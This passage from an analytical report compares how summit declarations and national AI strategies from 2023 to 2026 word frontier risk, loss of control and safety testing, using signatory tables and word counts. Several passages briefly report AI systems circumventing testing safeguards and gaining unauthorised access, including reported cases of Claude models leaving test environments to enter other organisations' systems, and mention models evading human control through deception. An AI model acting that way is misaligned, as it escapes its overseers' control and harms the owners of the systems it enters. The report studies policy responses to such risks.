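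The French organisers had their own reasons to leave out catastrophic risk. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction". An American request to omit the subject would have required no concession from her, whereas dropping "inclusive" and "sustainable" would have meant changing the statement's title. The final text would be the same whether Washington asked for the omission, Paris preferred it, or both.

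To show who removed a phrase, a researcher would need a draft that contains it, a later draft that doesn't, and a record of who asked for the change. The drafts of 30 January and 10 February can't show this, because the wording is already absent from both. The Paris draft of 14 January would be more useful, because it predates President Trump taking office on 20 January. If that draft already had nothing on catastrophic risk, his administration can't have removed the wording, although the hosts could have left it out because they expected him to object.

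## Who signed: separating changed wording from changed membership

Every signatory has to accept every sentence of a joint text, so the wording can weaken when the group grows even if no government has changed its mind. This is the composition problem. Suppose five governments would sign anything up to strength 3 on the codebook's scale, and two others would sign nothing above 1. The five write a text alone, and it scores 3. They invite the other two, and the next text scores 1. The five then write a third text alone, and it scores 3 again. A reader could take these scores to mean that governments weakened their positions and later restored them, when only the membership changed.

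A government that signs a strong text was willing to accept strong wording, but signing a weak text doesn't show whether it would have accepted a stronger one. In the example, all seven governments signed the text that scored 1. The New Delhi declaration scores 0 on all three families, so endorsing it is almost no evidence of a government's view of frontier risk.

### Seven governments and seven texts

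| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris statement, Feb. 2025 | New Delhi, Feb. 2026 | September call 2026 | Paris Call, Nov. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
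| India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The September column uses the list published at the launch, and the last column uses the list the Dutch government published on 10 November. A "no" can mean that a government refused, stayed away or was not invited. For instance, only ten countries took part in the Seoul leaders' declaration, so India's and China's absence from it is not evidence that they objected.

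Canada signed all seven texts, including the Bletchley declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, and the New Delhi declaration, which mentions no danger. It is simpler to suppose that Canada signs whatever its partners can agree on than that it dropped the subject in 2025 and took it up again in September 2026. France, Japan and Britain also signed frontier-risk wording both early and late in the series.

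The United States, India and China signed texts with such wording in 2023 or 2024, but signed neither of the texts that brought it back. A change of position is most plausible for these three, but the table can't confirm it. At Bletchley, according to Courthouse News, China's vice-minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, said that AI should always remain "under human control". The September 2026 call has nearly the same sentence, and China didn't sign it. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), China was also not opposed to international oversight within the UN, which the call proposes that UN members explore. If China objected to the call, it was probably to something other than the principle of human control.

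### Two refusals in Paris

Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris statement of February 2025, and headlines tended to treat the two refusals as one event. Britain's stated reasons amounted to an objection that the text was too weak. The government said it agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address the harder questions of national security. It also pointed out that it had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

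The American objections were different. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry, and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". These remarks and the reported complaints about "inclusive", "sustainable" and international frameworks are objections to a text that did too much or did the wrong things. Washington gave less of a formal explanation than London, so its reasons are partly inferred from Vance's speech and unnamed sources.

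In the simple model of the composition problem, a government refuses to sign only when the wording is too strong for it. Britain's explanation implies that a government can also refuse because the wording is too weak. Coding both refusals as votes against frontier-risk language would therefore misclassify Britain's. A better log has a column for the direction of each refusal (too strong, too weak, about something else, or unexplained), with the government's own words beside it.

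Britain did not hold to that minimum a year later, when it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which barely mentions security and contains less on frontier risk than the text Britain had refused. Perhaps the explanation given in Paris was incomplete, and Britain also wanted to avoid signing a text the United States had rejected. That would fit both decisions, since the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration too, but it is a guess from two cases. The Paris Call of November 2026 is evidence against it, because Britain joined without the United States.

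### The September call

Støre and Stubb published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, two days before a UN Security Council meeting on AI. In it, leaders gave two reasons for acting. They had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and scientists and company executives had warned that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

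In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, an article for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reported that the heads of several of the largest AI companies had called for slower development, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed. When NRK asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he partly conceded the point but saw no alternative to diplomacy while a few companies in a few countries controlled the leading research.

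*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes Støre recruiting informally. He texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who answered within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Støre told the reporters that he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered. A group assembled this way resembles the second half of the worked example, in which the governments that already agree stop waiting for the rest.

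The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and should give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
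3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Norwegian readers got a stronger version of the third request. In a fact box from the news agency NTB, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen included, the institution summons states that cross the agreed limits. In the original, the thresholds concern what AI models can do, and no one is summoned for crossing them.

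In its own announcement, the office of the President of Finland cited the UN secretary-general's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity. The word "existential" doesn't appear in the joint call. The difference may reflect what twenty countries could accept, or only how press officers usually write, but counting the two documents together would attribute Finland's wording to all twenty countries.

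### The Paris Call

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people joined, many by video (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Macron said AI posed "real risks to our collective security". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States didn't sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

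The signatories presented their text as a continuation of earlier work, including the September call, and made three sets of commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It is to focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and misuse involving CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) materials, and on risks from autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

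The second concerns responsibility. All signatories promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires nothing in a country with no such standards. Developers promised mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", editing a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

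The third concerns warnings. The signatories committed to sharing information and to early warning systems, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The counts below follow the same rules and layout as those for the summit texts.

| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 238 | 877 |
| "Risk" | 5 (21.0) | 13 (14.8) |
| "Safety" | 3 (12.6) | 4 (4.6) |
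| "Safety", cleaned | 3 (12.6) | 3 (3.4) |
| "Frontier" | 2 (8.4) | 6 (6.8) |
| "Catastrophic", "severe" and similar | 0 | 0 |
| Control wording | 0 | 2 (2.3) |
| Testing or evaluation | 5 (21.0) | 10 (11.4) |

"Risk" returns to about the Bletchley rate in the Paris Call and exceeds it in the September call. The September rates are less reliable because the call has only 238 words, so each hit adds 4.2 per 1,000. The Paris Call is long enough for a fairer comparison, but it includes 144 words about what developers will do. Excluding those words lowers its rate for "risk" to 10.9, still far above the 1.3 of the February 2025 statement.

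Testing wording is more frequent in both texts than in any of the summit texts, but no term on the severe-harm list appears in either of the two. The signatories instead described risks, incidents and harm as "serious", which is not on the list. The list also omits "CBRN", which covers some of the weapons that the Seoul ministers spelled out. The zeros therefore partly reflect a list built from older texts, but neither group of governments wrote "catastrophic" or "severe".

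The September call scores zero for control wording even though control is its subject. It has "control" in its title and says that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", but no term on the list matches that phrase. One fix is to add the stem "circumvent*", which would match the call's passage on testing safeguards and "safeguard circumvention" in the Seoul ministers' statement. But it would also match a passage in the Paris Call about people removing a model's safeguards, which is misuse, so a person would still have to read every match.

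The strength scores are less dramatic than the rates. The September leaders' demand for mandatory testing scores only 2 because it is addressed to companies. Their second request, addressed to "governments", scores 3 if the leaders mean their own governments and 2 if they don't. The Paris Call's promise of a public repository scores 4 because anyone can check whether the repository exists. A strict coder could give it a 3 because there is no deadline and it isn't clear which of the governments, researchers and companies included in "we" will build the repository.

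### Late arrivals and totals that disagree

The list of signatories to the Paris Call changed within a day. The Canadian Prime Minister's copy, dated 9 November, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, with a note that the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated". The Dutch government's list from the next morning adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine countries. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Sakana may have withdrawn or been left out by mistake.

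Both lists give 9 November as the date of signing, so the Dutch page makes the three countries that joined later look like founding signatories. Stanciuc's article appeared several hours after the Dutch page and still reported six countries and ten companies.

The wording changed too. In the Canadian copy, the signatories want immediate results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch and French copies add "and verification". The addition doesn't affect any of the counts, but verification is the hard part of any international agreement on AI. Someone who read only the Canadian copy would think the signatories had avoided the word in that sentence. The stronger version has more signatories, which is the opposite of what the composition problem predicts, although the copies don't show whether the word was there before the new countries joined.

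The September call has 22 names on its launch list. The Finnish release correctly describes them as 22 leaders from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) has 21 in its headline and 22 in its web address. Counting Finland twice gives 21 countries, and counting every name as a country gives 22, so the totals could differ without anyone having joined in between.

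Older totals have similar problems. One published list for the February 2025 Paris statement prints Estonia twice, which inflates a count of its entries by one, and the New Delhi totals range from 88 to 91. These discrepancies do not affect word counts, which exclude the lists, but they do affect any calculation of the share of signatories that did something. A dated list of names is safer to use than a total.

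### Holding the governments fixed

One way around the composition problem is to follow governments that signed more than one text. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the September call and the Paris Call, seven weeks apart. In September they called for mandatory testing before release. In November's Paris Call, which companies also signed, developers undertook to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Paris Call also replaced the institution that might set standards and enable verification with the question of "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and it omitted the September call's capability thresholds.

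The November text is probably weaker in places because some or all of the companies and additional governments wouldn't have signed the September wording. It seems unlikely that five governments became less willing to sign strong wording in seven weeks. But the November text also mentions loss of control, which the September text doesn't, and includes a promise from developers to be able to shut their models down. A company's promise to do something may be worth more than a demand by twenty countries that it do so.

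A government's absence from the September call is also a poor guide to its position. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. Yet Zeff and colleagues report that Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney at about the time Støre was recruiting, and that the French government had asked the Security Council to take up AI and security. Seven weeks later Macron hosted the Paris Call. Britain was also absent, and Stanciuc noted that in the same week its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Both governments seem to have been pursuing their own projects.

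The same method gives some evidence about the earlier fall. Eight EU countries signed the September call: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Nineteen months before, all eight had signed the Paris statement, which has no frontier-risk language. Either all eight became more worried in the meantime, which the incidents of 2026 make quite possible, or at least some of them would have accepted stronger wording in 2025 if anyone had offered it, or both.

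A larger group doesn't by itself explain why the language disappeared in Paris. Bletchley's 28 countries already included the United States and China, and they had agreed on "catastrophic". Norway, Kazakhstan and South Africa were among the governments that joined the series in Paris, and all three signed the September call. They were probably not the obstacle in 2025, though many other newcomers have never been offered a strong text to sign. The hosts' preferences and the arrival of a new American administration fit the timing better than the number of signatories does.

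### The G7 as a test

The G7 should offer a cleaner comparison because its membership doesn't change: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, with the EU taking part. In October 2023, just before Bletchley, its leaders issued the results of the Hiroshima process, including what Courthouse News described as an 11-point voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. The code covers all three families. Developers should consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, guard against models that copy themselves, and use red-teaming and independent outside testing.

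In June 2025 the same seven countries met at Kananaskis in Canada and issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity. As Kraus pointed out, the word "safety" never appears in it. The fall in frontier-risk language therefore appears even when the signatories stay the same, at least in the sense that the group wrote about self-replicating models in 2023 and published a text on AI without the word "safety" in 2025.

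Comparing rates for the two documents would exaggerate the change. One instructs developers on managing risk, and the other is about growth and adoption, so they wouldn't count as a pair under the rules for national documents. The leaders had also changed, with only Macron and Italy's Giorgia Meloni, of the seven in office in October 2023, still in office at the time of the Kananaskis summit. Using a fixed list of countries removes the effect of new members but not of elections.

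The evidence that the G7 returned to the subject is weaker. The signatories of the Paris Call credited "the G7 Evian AI meeting", held under the French presidency in 2026, with helping to lay the groundwork. But they are a different group of governments, and their statement doesn't establish that the G7 itself agreed any wording on severe harm, loss of control or testing at Evian. Five of the seven members did sign such wording outside the G7 that autumn: Germany in September; Britain, France and Japan in November; and Canada both times. The United States signed neither text. Nor did Italy, though von der Leyen signed the September text for the European Commission.

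Carney chaired the Kananaskis summit, which published a statement without the word "safety". Fifteen months later, he agreed within ten minutes to join a call for mandatory testing. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted stronger wording in 2025 and known that the American delegation wouldn't accept it. The joint texts can't show which explanation is right, because he would have signed both texts either way. Canada's own writing on AI is better evidence, because Canada didn't need any other country to agree to the wording.

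## National strategies: United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Europe

Among these governments, the United States offers the best comparison of national documents, because two presidents with very different views on regulating AI have both issued documents about frontier models since 2023. It is also the only one with enough evidence to judge all three families of wording. The evidence for Britain, Canada, Australia, France and the EU comes mostly from documents other than their strategies. It casts doubt on some popular comparisons but doesn't show whether the strategies changed.

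### Which American documents match

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) two days before the Bletchley summit. Its closest match under President Trump is his order of 2 June 2026, since both concern government review of advanced models. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 can usefully be compared with the accord that Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

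The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has no counterpart of the same kind among these documents, but we can still check which dangers it mentions. A mention is stronger evidence than an omission, because a plan for building up an industry could easily have left out weapons.

The table covers the plan's three main parts, roughly 7,000 words in total, and excludes its introduction and headings. The last column includes only hits about dangers from frontier models or tests for those dangers.

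| Search | All hits | Relevant hits |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | 1 | 0 |
| "Risk" | 14 | 5 |
| Severe-harm list | 0 | 0 |
| Loss-of-control list | 3 | 0 |
| Safety-testing list | 19 | 6 |
| Weapons terms (weapon*, CBRN*, pathogen*) | 4 | 4 |
| Cyber* | 13 | 3 |

A search for "safety" alone would miss the discussion of frontier risk in the Trump administration's plan, where the word appears only in "safety-critical", a description of uses of AI such as running infrastructure. Near the end of the plan, officials wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and gave cyberattacks and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) weapons as examples. They recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these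 risks.

The severe-harm list misses this passage because other words separate "biological" from "weapons", and the plan does not contain "catastrophic" or "severe". Only the table's separate count of weapons terms shows that the plan mentions the subject.

The safety-testing list overcounts, since only six of its 19 hits concern tests for dangers, and two of those come from one sentence that appears in two places. Seven more are about evaluation in general, mostly of how well AI systems perform. Five concern other matters, such as the labour market and workflows at the Department of Defense. The remaining hit is a proposal to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

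That proposal also contains one of the three matches for loss of control, because "alignment" is on the list of terms. The other two refer to "international alignment" on export controls and the "alignment of workforce investments". Even matches for "frontier" need checking, since officials used the word once for new sources of energy.

The plan's rate for "risk" is about 2 per 1,000 words, against 15.9 in the Bletchley Declaration. Much of that gap has little to do with frontier AI. "Risk" appears 13 times in the principles section of Biden's order, but only three times in the paragraph on safe and secure AI. The other ten uses concern subjects such as dominant firms, health at work, privacy and the government's own use of AI. An administration that stopped writing about those subjects would considerably lower its rate for "risk", even if it kept the same language on weapons.

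### Weapons stayed and loss of control went

Biden's order and Trump's plan each briefly list what the most capable models might do, and the lists are similar enough to compare directly. The order's list is part of its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety. Such a model might, for example, make it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

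The plan lists cyberattacks, CBRNE weapons and "novel security vulnerabilities". The first two are also on Biden's list, in slightly different words, but security vulnerabilities replace models that evade human control. These are different kinds of problem, because a vulnerability is a weakness that someone else can exploit, while a model that evades control is itself getting around the people in charge.

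Biden's order also required companies to report the results of tests for "self-replication or propagation". The search list matches "self-replication", but its stem "evad*" does not match the order's "evasion", so a count would understate the order's coverage of loss of control. The plan has no equivalent of either phrase.

The nearest thing in the plan is a proposed research programme on "AI control systems" and interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it. AI safety researchers usually use "AI control" to mean ways to stop a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. A coder who knows that usage could reasonably score the sentence proposing the programme as a stated intention, 3 on the strength scale.

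But officials justified the research by saying that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other fields "where lives are at stake", which is a concern about reliability. A sentence has to name a danger to count, so this one scores 0 for loss of control, although it is a close call. The research might be the same whichever reason officials gave.

### How "security" outlived "safety"

The Trump administration dropped the word "safety" but kept "security", which Biden's administration had already used alongside it. The first principle in Biden's order is that AI "must be safe and secure", and the paragraph goes on to discuss biotechnology, cybersecurity and "other national security dangers". In the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the commitment under the heading about safe products is to "internal and external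 security testing".

Kraus's explanation is that some Republicans believed "AI safety" was often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused a nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" linked to censorship about race and gender. The belief had some basis in how Democrats had used the word. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the companies' commitments, includes biological weapons and models that "self-replicate" among the subjects for testing, but also "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination".

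The Action Plan fits this explanation fairly well. It calls for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's standard guide to managing AI risks. None of these subjects belongs to the three families. If officials avoided "safety" because it suggested those subjects, the word's disappearance is weak evidence of their views on bioweapons.

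It doesn't explain why the administration also dropped loss of control. The risk of models deceiving their supervisors has no obvious connection to race or gender, and officials could have listed it as a security risk alongside cyberattacks. Perhaps they thought the danger was speculative, or associated it with the same people who talked about safety. Either way, this part of the change looks like a real narrowing of what the administration would call a risk.

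On biosecurity, Trump's plan is stricter than Biden's order in one respect. Both cover companies that make synthetic DNA to order, which someone could use to build a dangerous pathogen. Biden wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but let suppliers show this "through an attestation". Trump's officials wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Only Biden's order set a deadline, so it is debatable which text is stronger overall. Still, the plan's passage is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from catastrophic risk, and searches using any of the three lists miss it.

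### From "shall require" to "may provide"

Biden's and Trump's orders both provide for testing, but they differ in who has to do it. Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report the results of their red-team tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025.

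Trump's own order of June 2026 created a voluntary review. According to THE Journal's *White House Issues New AI Security Framework* (2026), companies may give the government their most advanced models before release so that officials can evaluate security risks. Trump had refused to sign an AI order in May because he worried about losing ground to China, so it was not certain that an American order would again include pre-release testing.

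The strength scale can give a voluntary scheme and a compulsory one the same score of 4 if an outsider can check whether they exist. The codebook needs another column for whether a measure is required, requested or optional. Coders would then record American wording on testing as present in both orders, but required in the first and optional in the second.

Some of the relevant wording was also secret. In September 2026, three months after the second order, a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for the reviews. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to "a confidential process". Under the order, officials could test models, but the framework presumably determined whether they would look for loss of control or only for weapons and cyberattacks. Because the government withheld the framework, a count of published documents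 can miss the most important passage.

### The White House accord

Loss-of-control wording reappeared in the accord of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while other reports call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Because of the two names, anyone compiling a corpus from news reports could easily list the accord twice.

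The accord is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of checks:

1. Controls on their own models.
2. An internal team to make sure that those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing from outside.
4. A committee of independent board members to oversee the other three.

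Most of the frontier-risk wording is in the first layer. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* quotes it in full. Each company is to "monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment". The monitoring should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats". Companies must also make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

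In this passage, "alignment" has its technical meaning of whether a model pursues what its makers intended. Removing false hits leaves none for loss of control in the Action Plan and one in this passage. Without that correction, the count would appear to fall from three in the plan to one in the passage.

The change is clearer in the phrase about hacking. In 2025 American officials wrote about what people might do with powerful models, but the text the president signed in 2026 was about what the models might do without anyone intending it. Mascellino connects the phrase to recent disclosures by three of the companies, including Anthropic's report of four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

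The call that Støre and Stubb had launched eight days earlier described much the same danger, but the United States did not sign it. Its absence is therefore better explained by who was asking, or by the proposed international institution, than by a failure to recognise the problem.

The word "safe" had also become acceptable again. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that every company is responsible for developing its technology "safely" and that the controls are critical to "a safe future for everyone". Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety".

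Duball's news report, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, misquotes the promise about hacking as covering models that access systems "in intended ways", which reverses its meaning. A word search would not reveal the error.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2026

Both company agreements cover all three families, but they differ on testing. In 2023, companies committed to testing their models before release, partly with independent experts, and the White House text listed the dangerous abilities to test for. Under the 2026 agreement, an outside auditor is reportedly meant to assess whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection" work as intended. The auditor could do this by testing the models or by inspecting procedures.

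Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models during training as well as after deployment. In the Paris Call six weeks later, developers also promised shutdown mechanisms that would work during training and internal use. After the incidents of 2026, testing a model just before its release must have seemed too late.

The list of dangers also changed. Both agreements include biological, chemical and cyber risks. The 2023 list also had radiological risks, self-replication and the social harms mentioned above, none of which appears in the accord's first layer. The phrase "areas like" allows for other subjects, so the omission of radiological risks is weak evidence that they were excluded. The new wording on control is broader than "self-replicate" in one way, because it covers any unintended access to a technical system.

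On the strength scale, the companies' promises score 4, since anyone can ask whether a company has hired an auditor or formed a board committee. The government's part scores lower because Trump signed the accord, but only the companies made commitments in it. On legislation, the signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

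The accord is therefore difficult to use as evidence of national policy. It shows that the president was willing to sign wording about alignment, which went further than what his administration had published in the Action Plan. But it scores no more than 2 as a statement of what the government itself would do.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Until then, "superintelligence" had usually meant AI far more capable than people, and a researcher might well have included it in a list of terms for extreme risk. In American documents written after the order, it can refer to any AI. Because of the change of name, a search for the term will show a sudden rise in apparent concern, while a search for "AI safety" may show a fall. Comparisons across that date need to treat "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"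 as the same term.

### Britain after the change of name

The change from "safety" to "security" in the name of Britain's institute resembles the American change of wording and reflects a similar narrowing of focus. Kraus notes that the renamed institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had planned to study bias and misinformation.

But British officials kept using the word "safety". In December 2025, ten months after the change of name, Britain and South Korea said in a joint statement that their institutes would work together on "AI safety research" and on "emerging AI safety and security risks" (UK government, *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership Forum*, 2025). The word may have come from the Korean side, whose institute was still called the Korean AI Safety Institute, but Britain at least accepted it.

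The network that connects such institutes appears in the statement as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. That name also omits "safety", though the institutes' work under it still included "safe and trustworthy AI". Names seem to have changed faster than the language used to describe the work.

By autumn 2026 the emphasis was on security again. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the prime minister's September commitment to work towards standards so that the most capable systems are "developed securely and with appropriate transparency". The institute wrote that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing them. It said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

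These two documents suggest that wording about frontier testing continued in Britain even as the vocabulary changed. But neither can stand in for a national strategy. One is a joint statement, and the other is a post by an institute that exists to test models and would write about testing even if the cabinet had lost interest.

The usual British comparison has a different fault, which is that it pairs documents on different subjects. The 2023 white paper was about how to regulate AI, while the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is a programme for growth. The white paper is better compared with the government's 2024 response to the consultation on it. Kraus cites the Opportunities plan as part of the retreat, noting that Britain published it while delaying legislation. That is fair as a point about priorities, but a lower count of "risk" in the plan would partly reflect its subject.

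### Canada and Australia

Carney's signatures do not show whether he changed his mind after the G7 statement of June 2025. If the summary in *Conditional Endorsement* is accurate, Canada's current strategy is a partial answer, because its CAD 50 million for the country's AI safety institute is a specific commitment that covers testing.

That is some evidence that Canada's interest in testing goes beyond signing what its partners propose. It doesn't explain the G7 statement, because Carney could have changed his mind before the government wrote the strategy. A Canadian policy document from around June 2025 would be more useful. Kraus mentions a memorandum between the Canadian and British institutes from about that time, which shows that official work continued, but it is a much lower-level document than a national plan.

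The obvious Australian documents to compare are the government's interim response of January 2024 and its National AI Plan of December 2025. Like the British pair, they were written for different purposes: the first answered a consultation about regulation, and the second is a plan for AI in general. A fall in frontier-risk language between them would therefore at most suggest a change in emphasis. Australia joined the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but its membership doesn't show how its strategies describe frontier risk.

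Choosing an earlier plan instead is also a problem, because Britain's previous national strategy and Australia's previous action plan both date from 2021, before ChatGPT made powerful general-purpose models a political subject. If governments started writing about severe risk in 2023 and stopped in 2025, a comparison of 2021 with 2025 could show no change, or even a rise. For governments that publish a strategy only every few years, the matching rules may leave out the period in which the claimed retreat began. Consultation responses and other documents from 2023 and 2024 are still worth reading, as long as they stay out of the paired counts.

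### France and the EU

France changed its position on AI regulation before Trump returned to office, so his administration may not fully explain Europe's change of tone. According to Kraus, France proposed in 2022 that the EU's AI Act be extended to general-purpose models. In late 2023, at about the time it signed the warning at Bletchley, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models. The three governments argued in a joint paper for self-regulation, so that European companies could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

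That sentence is about competition and could have come from the Paris summit of 2025. In 2023, France was evidently using the language of risk at a safety summit and the language of competition in a negotiation that affected French companies such as Mistral. A researcher could accurately describe France as worried about catastrophe or impatient with regulation, depending on which document they chose.

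France's own documents need similar care. The 2024 report came from a commission that advised the government, while the 2025 strategy came from the government itself. Advisers can raise a danger without having to fund a response, so a difference between the two documents might reflect who wrote them. The late-2023 paper also came from the government, but France wrote it with two other countries.

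The EU's AI Act has a legal category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable ones. The 2025 code of practice tells developers of general-purpose models how they can meet their duties under the Act. In the same year the European Commission issued the AI Continent Action Plan, which has the very different purpose of building up European AI.

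Legislators have to describe a danger in some detail if companies' duties depend on it, but officials writing an industrial plan don't. Any count of frontier-risk language would therefore probably show different trends in the legal texts and the action plan, even if nobody in Brussels had changed their mind about the risk. Someone could cite the plan as evidence of a European retreat or the code as evidence against one, so the two kinds of document belong in separate series.

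Kraus's other European evidence is also inconclusive. He notes that the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025 and that Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in introducing the AI Act's rules. Both events concern how much to regulate. They are consistent with an unchanged description of systemic risk, and the Act remained law.

### Verdicts

In the table, "held steady" means the later documents name much the same dangers, and "reworded" means the subject remained but the main terms changed. "No verdict" means the evidence above doesn't include a suitable pair of documents, so it doesn't mean "no change".

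| Government | Severe harm | Loss of control | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Held steady on weapons and cyberattacks | Dropped in the 2025 plan, returned in the 2026 accord | Reworded as national security evaluation; required in 2023, voluntary in 2026 |
| Britain | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict on strategies; still present in other official texts in 2025 and 2026 |
| Canada | No verdict | No verdict | Present in the current strategy, according to a summary; no verdict on change |
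| Australia | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| France | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| European Union | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

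## National strategies: China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

China allows a closer like-for-like comparison over time than any Western government, because TC260, its national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, September 2025 and September 2026. All three have the same core of risks, technical countermeasures and wider governance measures. The series begins ten months after Bletchley, so it doesn't cover any changes in Chinese wording in the first months after the summit.

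The frameworks are technical guidance, not an economic plan. The 2024 wording below and the 2026 headings come from the official English versions. Translations of the 2026 body text and of the other Chinese documents are unofficial.

### The 2024 framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has roughly 4,500 words of English body text. The counts below exclude headings and the summary table at the end. As with the American plan, a hit is "relevant" if it concerns dangers from frontier models or tests for those dangers.

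| Search | All hits | Relevant hits |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk" | 49 | 4 |
| Severe-harm list | 3 | 3 |
| Loss-of-control list | 3 | 2 |
| Safety-testing list | 14 | 0 |

A catalogue of risks uses the word "risk" often, so a high count here is a poor measure of attention to frontier AI. Most of the 49 hits concern matters such as data leaks, biased training data and unreliable chips. One is a complaint that "certain countries" use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software.

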